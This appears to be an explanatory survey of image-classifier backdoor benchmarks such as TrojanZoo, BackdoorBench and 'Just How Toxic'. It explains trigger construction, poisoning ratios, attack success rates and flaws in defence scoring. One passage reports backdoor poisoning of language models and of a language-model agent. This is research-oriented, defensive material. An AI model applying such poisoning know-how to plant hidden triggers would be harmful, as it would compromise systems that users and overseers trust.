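# Backdoor benchmarks for image classifiers and their effect on research

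## How a backdoor gets into an image classifier, and what a benchmark has to fix

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as cat, truck or stop sign. Engineers train a neural network on thousands of labelled pictures, adjusting its numerical weights until its outputs mostly match the labels. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that an attacker plants in such a model and that appears only when the input has a *trigger*, a pattern or image change that the attacker chooses. On all other pictures, the model works as its owner expects. Many papers call a backdoor a trojan, and that word appears in the names of several benchmarks.

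The first two attacks of this kind, BadNets and Blended, date from 2017. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who lacks the hardware to train a model and so hires a cloud service or downloads a finished model. The user tests the model on pictures the supplier has never seen and accepts it if its accuracy is high enough. A backdoored model passes this test because the pictures don't contain the trigger. In one experiment on traffic signs, the trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. Three backdoored models, each with a different sticker, classified more than 90% of stop signs bearing the sticker as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, close to the 90.0% of a model without a backdoor.

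Many more attacks and defences followed, and their inventors often tested them under inconsistent settings, as Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) complained in *TrojanZoo*. From 2020 on, research groups built benchmarks, which are shared datasets, code and scores for comparing results between groups. A single attack shows how many details such a comparison depends on.

### One attack, step by step

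The usual test case is the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) includes this case in a large benchmark, and its supplementary material gives the exact settings. The trigger is a pure white square, 3 by 3 pixels, flush in the bottom right corner. The *target class*, the class that the attacker wants the classifier to assign to triggered images, is class 0, airplanes.

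The *poisoning ratio* is the share of training images that the attacker alters. At a ratio of 5%, the attacker picks 2,500 of the 50,000 training images, paints the square onto each and changes its label to "airplane". Training then runs as usual. Every altered image has the square and the label "airplane", whatever else it shows, so the network learns to associate the two, along with the ordinary patterns in the data. Gu and colleagues found filters dedicated to the trigger in the first layer of a small digit classifier. BackdoorBench's code repository has poisoned images and backdoored models to download.

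*Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly, and the attacker needs it to stay high. *Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. To measure it, the tester paints the square onto the test images and counts how many the model classifies as airplanes. The tester excludes the 1,000 real airplanes, because "airplane" is the correct answer for them with or without a backdoor. If the model classifies 8,550 of the remaining 9,000 images as airplanes, the ASR is 95%.

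*Robust accuracy* is the share of those triggered images that still receive their true class. It and the ASR cannot add up to more than 100%, and the shortfall matters. Suppose a defence pushes the ASR from 95% down to 5% but robust accuracy only reaches 70%. The backdoor is nearly dead, yet a quarter of the triggered images now get some third label that is also wrong. (Some benchmarks merge such figures into a composite score.)

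An attacker may need far fewer than 2,500 images. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) reports an ASR of 91.8% on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger on 50 images, and 98.4% with 500. Both results use images picked by the paper's own selection rule rather than at random.

Even "5%" and "ASR" can be defined in more than one way. Gu and colleagues add triggered copies to the training set and keep the originals, so at 5% their recipe would produce a training set of 52,500 images, 2,500 of them poisoned. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) measures ASR only on test images from one class and averages over ten random pairs of classes, which gives a different quantity from the 9,000-image count.

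### Triggers as a formula

Pang and colleagues describe a trigger *r* by three parts: a mask *m*, a transparency α and a pattern *p*(*x*). Combined with a clean image *x*, they give the triggered image:

$$x \oplus r = (1-m)\odot\big[(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,p(x)\big]+m\odot x$$

The symbol ⊙ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A pixel is unchanged where the mask is 1, and where the mask is 0 it becomes α times the pattern pixel plus (1 − α) times the original pixel.

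For the BadNets square on CIFAR-10, the mask is 0 on nine corner pixels and 1 on the other 1,015, α is 1, and the pattern is white, so the nine pixels turn white and the rest stay the same. Blended sets the mask to 0 everywhere and keeps α small, so the whole image shifts slightly towards the pattern. The BackdoorBench supplement specifies a Hello Kitty picture at α = 0.2, so a pixel of brightness 100 (on a scale from 0 to 255) under a pattern pixel of 200 becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120.

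In the formula, a higher α gives the pattern more weight. In the experiments of Pang and colleagues, however, a higher α goes with a fainter trigger, and the ASR of most attacks drops sharply once α exceeds 0.6. There, α apparently means transparency in the everyday sense. Anyone who copies an α from one paper into another group's code could end up with a nearly opaque trigger instead of a faint one.

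WaNet, an attack from 2021, bends the image slightly with one fixed warping function and uses the distortion as the trigger, instead of adding a pattern. One can fit WaNet into the formula by setting *p*(*x*) to the warped image, α to 1 and the mask to 0 everywhere, but the mask and the transparency then give no information about the attack.

### What the attacker controls

A *threat model* is a stated set of assumptions about what the attacker and defender can see and change, including whether the attacker can change labels. In *dirty-label* attacks such as BadNets and Blended, the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned images, so a frog might be labeled "airplane". A *clean-label* attack such as SIG leaves the labels correct. SIG adds a wave pattern to images that already belong to the target class, and the network learns to associate the pattern with that class.

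A clean-label attack can poison only images of the target class, which make up 10% of CIFAR-10. *SoK*, a study of 183 papers on backdoor defences (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), points out that they make up just 1% of CIFAR-100. A clean-label attack can therefore poison 5% of the training set in CIFAR-10 but not in CIFAR-100.

Threat models also differ in whether the attacker can only tamper with data or also controls the training. Gu and colleagues assumed a supplier who could do anything, including setting the weights by hand, but their attack needs only altered data, so benchmarks classify it as a data-tampering attack. WaNet's attacker must also control the training, so that the chosen warp activates the backdoor and other warps do not. The table lists the eight attacks in the first edition of BackdoorBench, as Wu and colleagues describe them.

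| Attack | What it does to the image | Labels | Attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Stamps a small fixed patch over a few pixels | Dirty | Data |
| Blended | Mixes a faint second picture into the whole image | Dirty | Data |
| Label-consistent (LC) | Perturbs target-class images so that, to a pre-trained network, they resemble triggered images of another class | Clean | Data |
| SIG | Adds a sinusoidal wave to target-class images | Clean | Data |
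| Low-frequency (LF) | Adds a smooth perturbation without the high-frequency traces that give other triggers away | Dirty | Data |
| SSBA | Hides a string in the image with an auto-encoder, which makes the trigger different for each image | Dirty | Data |
| Input-aware | Trains a generator that produces a new trigger for each image | Dirty | Data and training |
| WaNet | Warps the image slightly | Dirty | Data and training |

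Pang and colleagues include several attacks that focus more on the model itself. TrojanNN shapes its patch to excite neurons that clean images rarely activate. Latent Backdoor targets the network's internal representation of the image, so the backdoor survives when a user retrains the model for another task. Input-Model Co-optimization (IMC) tunes the trigger and the model together.

An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence it will face. Adversarial Backdoor Embedding is an example. Several defences rely on triggered and clean images producing different activations in the classifier, so the attack trains a second network to tell these activations apart and trains the classifier to defeat that network.

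### Where a defence can act

Before training, the defender can try to clean a suspect dataset. In Activation Clustering, the defender trains a provisional model, clusters its internal responses to the images in each class, and removes the smaller of the two clusters in the target class.

Other defences change the training itself. Networks learn triggered images faster than ordinary ones, so Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) sets aside the images whose error falls fastest in the early rounds and then trains the model to unlearn them.

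A defender may have only the trained model and a few clean images. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that would make the model classify images from all other classes as that class. It treats an abnormally small change as a sign of a trigger. A program like this, which checks whether a trained model contains a backdoor, is called a *detector*.

The last opportunity to defend against a backdoor comes at inference, when the deployed model receives a new image. STRIP blends that image with clean ones and checks how much the model's predictions vary. If they hardly vary, a trigger is probably determining them.

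The same defense can be used at more than one of these stages. BackdoorBench uses Activation Clustering to clean training data, while Pang and colleagues use it at inference to filter incoming images. A table that lists only the method's name doesn't show which use was tested.

Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed act after training. The simplest is fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of clean images in the hope that the backdoor fades. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, then fine-tunes the model. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) uses a fine-tuned copy of the model as a teacher for a second round of fine-tuning. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) removes the neurons that are most sensitive to small changes in their weights. Two other methods that recur in comparisons need the training data. Spectral Signatures removes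 images whose representations in the network are statistical outliers, then retrains on the rest. Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense (DBD) first trains most of the network without labels, so that false labels cannot affect that part.

A threat model includes what the defender has as well as what the attacker controls. In BackdoorBench, the fine-tuning defences receive clean images amounting to 5% of the training set. Someone who has downloaded a model from a public repository may have no such images.

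### The recurring datasets

Six collections of images account for most of the experiments.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Images (training / test) | Usual size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in greyscale | 10 | 60,000 / 10,000 | 28 × 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 32 × 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs in finer categories | 100 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 32 × 32 |
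| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 39,209 / 12,630 | 32 × 32 |
| Tiny ImageNet | A reduced version of ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 / 10,000 | 64 × 64 |
| ImageNet-1K | Photographs of objects and animals | 1,000 | More than 1 million in all | 224 × 224 |

Benchmarks can use different versions of a dataset under the same name. The "ImageNet" used by Pang and colleagues has ten classes instead of a thousand. Wu and colleagues list CIFAR-100 at 64 × 64 pixels, while Pang and colleagues list it at 32 × 32. If the 64 × 64 figure is not a misprint, a 3 × 3 patch covers a quarter as much of the image in Wu and colleagues' benchmark as it does in Pang and colleagues'.

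### What has to stay fixed

Two results are comparable only if they agree on all of these choices:

- the dataset, with its image size and number of classes;
- the network architecture and the training recipe, including the number of passes through the data, any augmentation (random flips or crops of the training images) and the random seed;
- the trigger's pattern, size, position and blending weight;
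- the poisoning ratio, the way the attacker selects images, and whether poisoned copies replace the originals or join them;
- dirty or clean labels, the target class, and the classes from which the trigger has to work (on CIFAR-10 with one architecture, *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found 97% success with many source classes and 58% with one);
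- what the attacker controls, and whether the attacker knows the defence;
- what the defender holds: clean images, the poisoned training set, the model's weights, or only its outputs;
- the defence's own settings, such as how much clean accuracy it may give up;
- the test images that enter the ASR, and the number of trained models behind each score. Pang and colleagues average over ten models with 100 triggered images each, while the main BackdoorBench results rest on one random seed.

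An *attack-defence pair* is one attack tested against one defence. The larger benchmarks build their comparison grids from these pairs.

No benchmark fixes every item for every purpose. TrojAI and the Trojan Detection Challenge are contests for detectors, and "Just How Toxic" is a benchmark of poisoning attacks. TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench supply code for both attacks and defenses. The 2024 paper *BackdoorBench*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, extends the original BackdoorBench. *BackdoorMBTI* (2024) covers text and audio as well as images. The 2025 entry is a survey that includes a common set of experiments.

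| Date | Benchmark | What it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | TrojAI | A pool of ready-made models, with the attacks behind them hidden from entrants; detection accuracy as the main score |
| 2020 | "Just How Toxic" | Poisoning budgets and training setups for comparing attacks |
| 2020 | TrojanZoo (Pang and colleagues) | Code for 8 attacks and 14 defences (as of February 2022); 6 scores for attacks and 10 for defences |
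| June 2022 | BackdoorBench (Wu and colleagues) | 8 attacks, 9 defences, 4 datasets, 5 architectures and 5 poisoning ratios from 0.1% to 10%; 8,000 evaluations |
| 2022 | Trojan Detection Challenge | A common set of networks for entrants to judge |
| January 2024 | BackdoorBench, extended (Wu and colleagues) | 12 attacks and 16 defences on 4 datasets and 4 architectures, with the same 5 ratios; 11,492 evaluations |
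| November 2024 | *BackdoorMBTI* | 17 attacks, 7 defences and 11 datasets across images, text and audio |
| November 2025 | *SoK* (Abad and colleagues) | 5 attacks and 16 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with 4 architectures and poisoning ratios from 0.5% to 20% |

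## Comparing attacks: the poisoning budget and the training setup

A fair comparison of two attacks keeps everything else fixed, including how many images the attacker may alter and by how much. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) found that research on poisoning and backdoors lacked controlled comparisons. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues measured how much this mattered by recreating the tests behind four well-known attacks and changing the conditions one by one. They then proposed a standard test.

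### The four attacks

Two of the four are backdoor attacks. In the other two, which are *triggerless*, the attacker picks one test image, the target image, and poisons the training data so that the trained model misclassifies that image without any change to it. All four are described as clean-label. The attacker starts from ordinary training images of a single class, the *base class*, which is usually the wrong class the attacker wants the model to output.

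Feature collision works on a network's internal representation of an image, its features *f*(*x*). The attacker changes a base image *x*_b until its features nearly match those of the target image *x*_t:

$$x_p=\arg\min_x \|f(x)-f(x_t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-x_b\|_2^2$$

The first term pulls the poisoned image's features towards the target's, and the second, weighted by β, keeps its pixels close to the original. If a poisoned frog picture has the features of a particular airplane, a model that learns to label the picture a frog will probably label that airplane a frog too. The convex polytope attack uses several poisoned images and arranges their features around the target's, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs.

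The hidden-trigger backdoor applies feature collision to a patch. The attacker adds the patch to images from the class to be misclassified, then alters base images until their features match those of the patched images. The patch never appears in the training set. In the clean-label backdoor, the attacker perturbs each base image to make its true class harder to recognise, then adds a small patch. The network can learn less from the object, so it relies more on the patch.

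### One change at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues began with one main setup from each original paper. These setups had little in common.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Model under attack | Training on the poisoned data | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 | AlexNet variant | Whole network, further training on CIFAR-10 | 92% |
| Convex polytope | 5 | ResNet-18 | Last layer only, on 500 CIFAR-10 images | 88% |
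| Clean-label backdoor | 500 | Narrow ResNet | From scratch on CIFAR-10 | 86% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 800 | Modified AlexNet | Last layer only, on all of CIFAR-10 | 69% |

Each figure comes from 100 trials. For each trial, the researchers drew one of ten trained models, a random target image, a base class and a set of base images. A trial succeeds if the model assigns the attacker's chosen label to the target image (with the patch added, for a backdoor). The success rate is the share of trials that succeed, whereas the ASR is a share of test images. The standard error of the success rate is at most 5 percentage points.

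They then changed the setups. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Change | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label | Hidden-trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| SGD, normalised pixel values and augmentation | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the model under attack | 4 | 88 (no change) | 80 | 18 |
| Pixel changes of at most 8/255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Pre-training on CIFAR-100, then CIFAR-10 | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
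| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | 86 (no change) | 2 |
| Target image flipped left to right | 7 | 40 | – | – |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual method of adjusting an image classifier's weights, but the original tests of feature collision and convex polytope used only models pre-trained with another method, Adam, and without augmentation. Schwarzschild and colleagues report in their main text that with SGD and augmentation, the two attacks' success rates fell to 51.00% and 19.09%, respectively. Their appendix gives 12% for convex polytope, which is more likely to be correct because a success rate over 100 trials must be a whole-number percentage.

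They conclude that SGD makes models much harder to poison, but their appendix supports this for only one of the two attacks. Adding normalisation and augmentation while keeping Adam already reduces the success rate to 42% for feature collision and 37% for convex polytope. Switching to SGD then lowers convex polytope's success rate by another 25 points but does not lower feature collision's. The changes also made the classifiers more accurate. The AlexNet variant classified 74% of clean test images correctly in the original setup and 86% after the changes.

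Other training settings also affect poisoning success. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) found that lower learning rates, which adjust the weights in smaller steps, reduced it disproportionately on CIFAR-10.

### Clean-label images that did not look clean

In a clean-label attack, a person who checks the data should see nothing wrong. Feature collision penalised changes to the image but set no limit on them, and in one example it made a cat unrecognisable. Convex polytope did set a limit, but it let each colour value change by up to 25.5 on the scale from 0 to 255, which was enough to cover an airplane in visible noise.

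Schwarzschild and colleagues borrowed a perturbation limit of 8 from research on adversarial examples (images altered at test time to fool a model). Under that limit, feature collision's score fell from 92% to 7%, so its original score had depended on images altered more than its own premise allowed. Convex polytope lost only 8 points, so it evidently depended little on the extra noise. The hidden-trigger result is harder to interpret because the paper gives that attack's original limit as 16 in one place and 8 in another.

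Visible damage does not always stop an attacker. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that evading automated filters may often matter more than looking natural.

### Fraction or count

Papers usually state the attacker's budget as a poisoning ratio. To test whether the ratio is enough, Schwarzschild and colleagues held it at 1% and enlarged the dataset from 500 images with 5 poisons to 50,000 images with 500. The success rate of convex polytope fell from 100% to 26%, while that of feature collision rose from 46% to 78%. The clean-label backdoor's success rate stayed below 10% up to 200 poisons, then reached 30% at 300 and 92% at 500. Two researchers could therefore report the same 1% budget but rank convex polytope and feature collision in opposite orders because their datasets differed in size.

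Neither the poisoning ratio nor the number of poisoned images is a good budget on its own. When the dataset grows at a fixed ratio, the numbers of poisoned and clean images both change, so their effects can't be separated. The paper's appendix has figures that separate them, from the transfer-learning setup that became part of the benchmark. They show that the same number of poisons is much less effective when there is more clean data. With 250 poisons, feature collision succeeds in 93% of trials when the dataset has 2,500 images, but in 14% when it has 25,000. The success rate of convex polytope drops from 49% to 2%.

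The poisoned share of the base class also changes. The smaller set has 250 images per class, so 250 poisons replace the entire base class, but they replace only a tenth of it in the larger set.

Research on language models, by contrast, suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. With 100 documents the attack failed. *SilentCall* (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 training runs of a language-model agent. No backdoor worked with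 fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data.

The difference is probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so adding more of it does not contradict the backdoor. A triggerless attack has to compete with clean images that resemble its target, and a bigger dataset has more of those. If that is right, backdoors in image classifiers may behave more like the language-model cases. The benchmark setup can't be used to test this, because neither of its backdoor attacks gets above 10% at any dataset size or budget tested.

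A theoretical argument also supports using the ratio. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if the most data-efficient learner needs *n* clean examples to get a prediction right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of size *N*. For a given task, the tolerable number would then grow in proportion to the dataset. However, the conjecture concerns the best possible defence and does not predict how ordinary training responds to a particular attack.

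Attacks are easier to compare when papers report the number of poisoned images, their share of the dataset and their share of the target class. *Checkerboard* (2026), which introduces a clean-label backdoor, reports all three. On CIFAR-10 it uses 20 poisoned images, which are 0.04% of the dataset and 0.4% of the target class. On a 100-class version of ImageNet it uses 520, which are 0.4% of the dataset and 40% of the target class.

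To estimate how many images an attacker could realistically place, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The most frequent source supplied between 5 and 14, depending on the class. On that basis they considered 10% of one class a large budget. In a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, that is only 0.01% of the images.

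### The standard settings and the new ranking

The benchmark fixes the following:

- **Targets.** A seeded random draw assigns the target and base images, so every attack faces the same ones.
- **Image changes.** No colour value may move by more than 8 out of 255. Backdoor attacks may use any 5 × 5 patch at test time.
- **CIFAR-10, transfer learning.** The user takes a network pre-trained on CIFAR-100, freezes it, and trains a new last layer on the first 250 images of each CIFAR-10 class. Of these 2,500 images, 25 are poisoned. The attacker has a ResNet-18. In the white-box test the user has the same network, and in the black-box test a VGG11 or a MobileNetV2.
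- **CIFAR-10, from scratch.** The training set has 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. Training lasts 200 passes, with SGD, random crops and flips. The score is the average over the three architectures.
- **TinyImageNet.** The attacker poisons 250 images. In the transfer test, pre-training uses the first 100 classes and the new last layer learns the other 100. Training from scratch uses all 200 classes and a VGG16.

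Each score is based on 100 trials, except those for training from scratch on TinyImageNet, which are based on 25. The results table adds two newer triggerless attacks. Bullseye Polytope refines convex polytope by placing the target near the centre of the poisons. Witches' Brew shapes the poisons so that training on them moves the weights towards misclassifying the target. Success rates are again in per cent.

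| Attack | CIFAR-10 transfer, white-box | CIFAR-10 transfer, black-box | CIFAR-10 from scratch | TinyImageNet transfer, white-box | TinyImageNet transfer, black-box | TinyImageNet from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.33 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.67 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.33 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26 | – | – | 32 |
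| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.67 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The benchmark changes the original ranking of the attacks, which put feature collision first and the hidden-trigger backdoor last. In white-box transfer, convex polytope does better than feature collision on CIFAR-10 but worse on TinyImageNet. Bullseye Polytope performs best in the white-box setting on both datasets, but its success rate is only about 10% when the attacker doesn't know the architecture. The clean-label backdoor's success rate falls from 86% in its own from-scratch setup to 1% in the benchmark's.

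Many of the small differences aren't meaningful, because most of the scores under 10% are within sampling error of one another. The appendix also repeats the CIFAR-10 transfer results with lower scores for four attacks. The hidden-trigger backdoor scores 2% there instead of 10%, which puts it below the clean-label backdoor. Its from-scratch average also looks like a mistake, since the three scores being averaged (0, 4 and 1) give 1.67.

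The limit of 8 restricts the backdoor attacks most, because it applies to any patch in the training images. The white square of BadNets would exceed it, and so would Blended at α = 0.2, which can shift a colour value by up to 51. Both attacks also change labels, which the benchmark does not allow. Its low backdoor scores are therefore no evidence about these two attacks, which recur most often in later benchmarks.

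### Unfair comparison or different threat model

Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that the differences between the original setups mostly do not reflect different threat models. This is clearly right for some of the differences. The original evaluation of convex polytope limited the attack's pixel changes but compared it with a version of feature collision that had no such limit. The hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded in 69% of trials with an 8 × 8 patch and in 20% with a 3 × 3 patch, the size that the clean-label backdoor used. The choice of classes also affected the scores, with feature collision reaching 92% on random pairs and 80% on the frog and airplane pair from its original paper. None of these choices follows from what the attacker can see or control, so any ranking that depends on them is unfair.

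In the black-box test, by contrast, the fall in feature collision's success to 4% shows how much the attack depends on knowing the model. The 92% result is still valid for an attacker who has that knowledge. An attacker can also prepare for an unknown model by crafting the poisons on several architectures at once. With 250 poisons in the benchmark's transfer setup, this raised the black-box success of feature collision from 17% to 69%. The flipped-target test likewise distinguishes an attacker who has the exact photograph from one who knows only what object will be in it.

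Augmentation, SGD and the choice of ResNet-18 belong in neither group, because the person training the model chooses them. Two attacks can still be compared fairly if both are tested without augmentation, but the results are a less reliable estimate of the danger to a normally trained classifier. Normal training does not stop every attack in the benchmark, since Witches' Brew succeeded in 45% of trials against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with augmentation.

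Using a common setup puts attacks designed for a different one at a disadvantage. Feature collision and convex polytope came out of work on transfer learning, so their scores near 1% when models are trained from scratch mainly show that they were tested outside their intended setting. It is fairest to compare attacks only in the columns of the results table that match their intended setup.

### Use since 2021

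The benchmark's scores cover only attacks from 2018 to 2020. Schwarzschild and colleagues opened the leaderboard to outside entries, but in June 2026 it still listed only their own six attacks. Researchers still use modified versions of the benchmark's code and settings.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, dispute the value of averaging over random targets, which the benchmark had introduced to address the problem of hand-picked targets. They ran Witches' Brew eight times on each pairing of 100 CIFAR-10 airplane images with the nine possible wrong labels, at a poisoning budget of 1%. The average success rate was 78.94%, but the attack succeeded every time for 58.67% of the pairs and in fewer than 40% of attempts for 17.44%.

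One proposal is to rank test images by how consistently clean models classify them during training, and to report attack success on the images that are hardest to attack. For airplanes, the attack succeeded in 47.28% of attempts on the hardest targets and 93.83% on the easiest. The gap also depends on the poisoning budget. For dogs, it was under 3 percentage points at a 1% budget, but at 0.1% the attack succeeded in 26% of attempts on hard targets and 66% on easy ones. The ranking did not work consistently on TinyImageNet.

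*SAGE* (Han, Atefi et al., 2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, follows the benchmark for triggerless attacks but runs 20 trials instead of 100 and adds pixel limits of 16 and 22. At the original limit of 8, with 500 poisons and a ResNet-18 trained from scratch for 200 passes, Witches' Brew succeeded in 75% of *SAGE*'s trials, compared with 45% in the benchmark. The standard error with 20 trials is about 10 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 30-point gap, and some unlisted detail of the setup probably differs.

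Neither group adopted the backdoor half of the benchmark. Xu and colleagues leave backdoors out because the difficulty of a backdoor attack depends largely on the trigger. Han and colleagues test four newer clean-label backdoors with their original settings. Each poisons 500 CIFAR-10 images, the benchmark's budget for training from scratch, and without a defence they reach an ASR of 90% to 94%. These attacks did not have to meet the benchmark's pixel limit, so the figures are not directly comparable with its 1% and 2.67%, but those older scores do not indicate how well clean-label backdoors can work now.

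## Scoring a defence: what the metrics reward

Attacks tested under a common setup can be ranked by attack success rate (ASR) alone, but a defence needs at least two numbers. It should lower the ASR without lowering clean accuracy, and many defences do one at the expense of the other. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) reports an example on CIFAR-10, where the LF attack produced a model with 93.01% clean accuracy and a 99.06% ASR. With Fine-Pruning, the figures were 92.05% and 21.32%, and with ABL they were 71.68% and 0.86%. Which defence ranks higher depends on how much clean accuracy one is willing to lose for a given reduction in ASR.

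### Where the triggered images go

Clean accuracy and ASR together still leave out what happens to triggered images that no longer go to the target class. Robust accuracy supplies part of the answer. Each triggered image gets the target class, its true class or some third class, so the three shares add up to 100%:

$$\text{ASR}+\text{robust accuracy}+\text{share given a third class}=1$$

ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 100%, as long as the tester leaves out images that belong to the target class. With those images in the test, a perfect CIFAR-10 classifier without a backdoor would have an ASR of 10% and a robust accuracy of 100%.

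Wu and colleagues treat the third share as a sign of how badly a defence recovers the true labels. In their tests it is smallest on CIFAR-10, followed by GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The number of classes rises in the same order, and they conclude that recovery is harder when there are more classes. But part of the share is ordinary classification error. Their normally trained ResNet classifies only 57.81% of Tiny ImageNet's test images correctly, so a model unaffected by the trigger would still mislabel about 42% of triggered images. Their explanation is more convincing for GTSRB, where the share is larger than on CIFAR-10 even though clean accuracy is higher (98.11% compared with 93.65%).

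### Two composite scores

The 2023 paper introduces a defence called FT-SAM. It fine-tunes the model while perturbing its weights, most strongly where the weights are large, because neurons with large weights are more likely to serve the backdoor. To compare FT-SAM with older defences, the paper also defined a score that combines ASR and clean accuracy, the *defence effectiveness rate* (DER; "rating" in the original):

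$$\text{DER}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[1+\max(0,\ \text{ASR}_0-\text{ASR}_1)-\max(0,\ \text{CA}_0-\text{CA}_1)\big]$$

CA is clean accuracy, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the values before and after the defence. Wu and colleagues adopted the DER in the extended BackdoorBench and added the *robust improvement rate* (RIR), which replaces the drop in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy (RA):

$$\text{RIR}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[1+\max(0,\ \text{RA}_1-\text{RA}_0)-\max(0,\ \text{CA}_0-\text{CA}_1)\big]$$

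Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Adding 1 and halving only fits the result to that scale. A DER of 0.9 means the ASR fell by 80 percentage points more than clean accuracy did.

The table applies the DER to five invented cases.

| Case | ASR before and after | Clean accuracy | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence at all | 100% → 100% | Unchanged | 0.50 |
| Partial defence, no side effects | 100% → 20% | Unchanged | 0.90 |
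| Complete defence, damaged classifier | 100% → 0% | Down 20 points | 0.90 |
| Complete defence against a weak attack | 40% → 0% | Unchanged | 0.70 |
| Classifier that outputs "truck" for every image | 100% → 0% | 93.65% → 10% | 0.58 |

A defence that leaves the model unchanged gets a DER of 0.5, whatever the attack. In the FT-SAM paper's CIFAR-10 tests, Neural Cleanse left clean accuracy and ASR unchanged for three of the ten attacks, presumably because it found no trigger, and its DER was 0.50 each time. A defence scores below 0.5 only if it lowers clean accuracy by more points than it lowers the ASR, so most of the useful range lies between 0.5 and 1.

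### What the DER treats as equal

The second and third cases tie because (0.8 − 0 + 1)/2 and (1 − 0.2 + 1)/2 are both 0.9. The DER gives a point of ASR the same weight as a point of clean accuracy. The two defences against LF at the start of this section also tie, at 0.884 each.

Most users would prefer one of the ABL and Fine-Pruning models to the other. The ABL model makes about 213 more mistakes per 1,000 ordinary images than the undefended model, while the Fine-Pruning model makes about 10 more. If one image in 1,000 has the trigger, the attacker succeeds against the Fine-Pruning model roughly once in 4,700 images. Fine-Pruning is clearly better for sorting holiday photographs, but perhaps neither model is acceptable for reading stop signs, and the DER does not show that.

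A defence can't remove more ASR than the attack had, so no defence can score above (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7 against the weak attack in the fourth case, which starts at 40%. The FT-SAM paper includes a version of BadNets that shifts every class to the next one instead of using a single target. On Tiny ImageNet, this attack reached an ASR of only 27.81%. FT-SAM reduced it to 2.09% and scored 0.61. On the same dataset, Fine-Pruning left Blended with an ASR of 34.40% but scored 0.78, because Blended had started at 97.57%. DERs are therefore comparable only between defences tested on the same backdoored model. Including attacks that barely worked lowers every defence's average DER.

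Because of the max terms, a defence gets no credit for raising clean accuracy and no penalty for raising the ASR. The FT-SAM paper justifies this by saying that such increases are rare, but its CIFAR-10 results include several. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by about 6 points on the models with the two clean-label attacks. Neural Cleanse raised the ASR of the Input-aware attack from 98.35% to 98.98% and scored 0.50, the same as a defence that does nothing.

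### A useless classifier with a passing score

The last row of the table assumes that the target class is "airplane" and that the backdoored model starts with an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 93.65%, Wu and colleagues' figure for normal training. If a defence replaces this model with a program that always outputs "truck", the ASR falls to 0. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images are trucks, so clean accuracy falls to 10%, a loss of 83.65 points. The DER is (1 − 0.8365 + 1)/2, or about 0.58, which is higher than the DER for leaving the model unchanged.

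The problem is worse on harder datasets, because a less accurate classifier has less accuracy to lose. On Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes and a starting accuracy of 57.81%, a constant output scores about 0.71. I-BAU, a published defence that searches for image changes that would mislead the model and trains the model to resist them, averaged 0.63 on Tiny ImageNet in the FT-SAM paper. A constant output would have scored higher, averaging about 0.67 from the same starting points.

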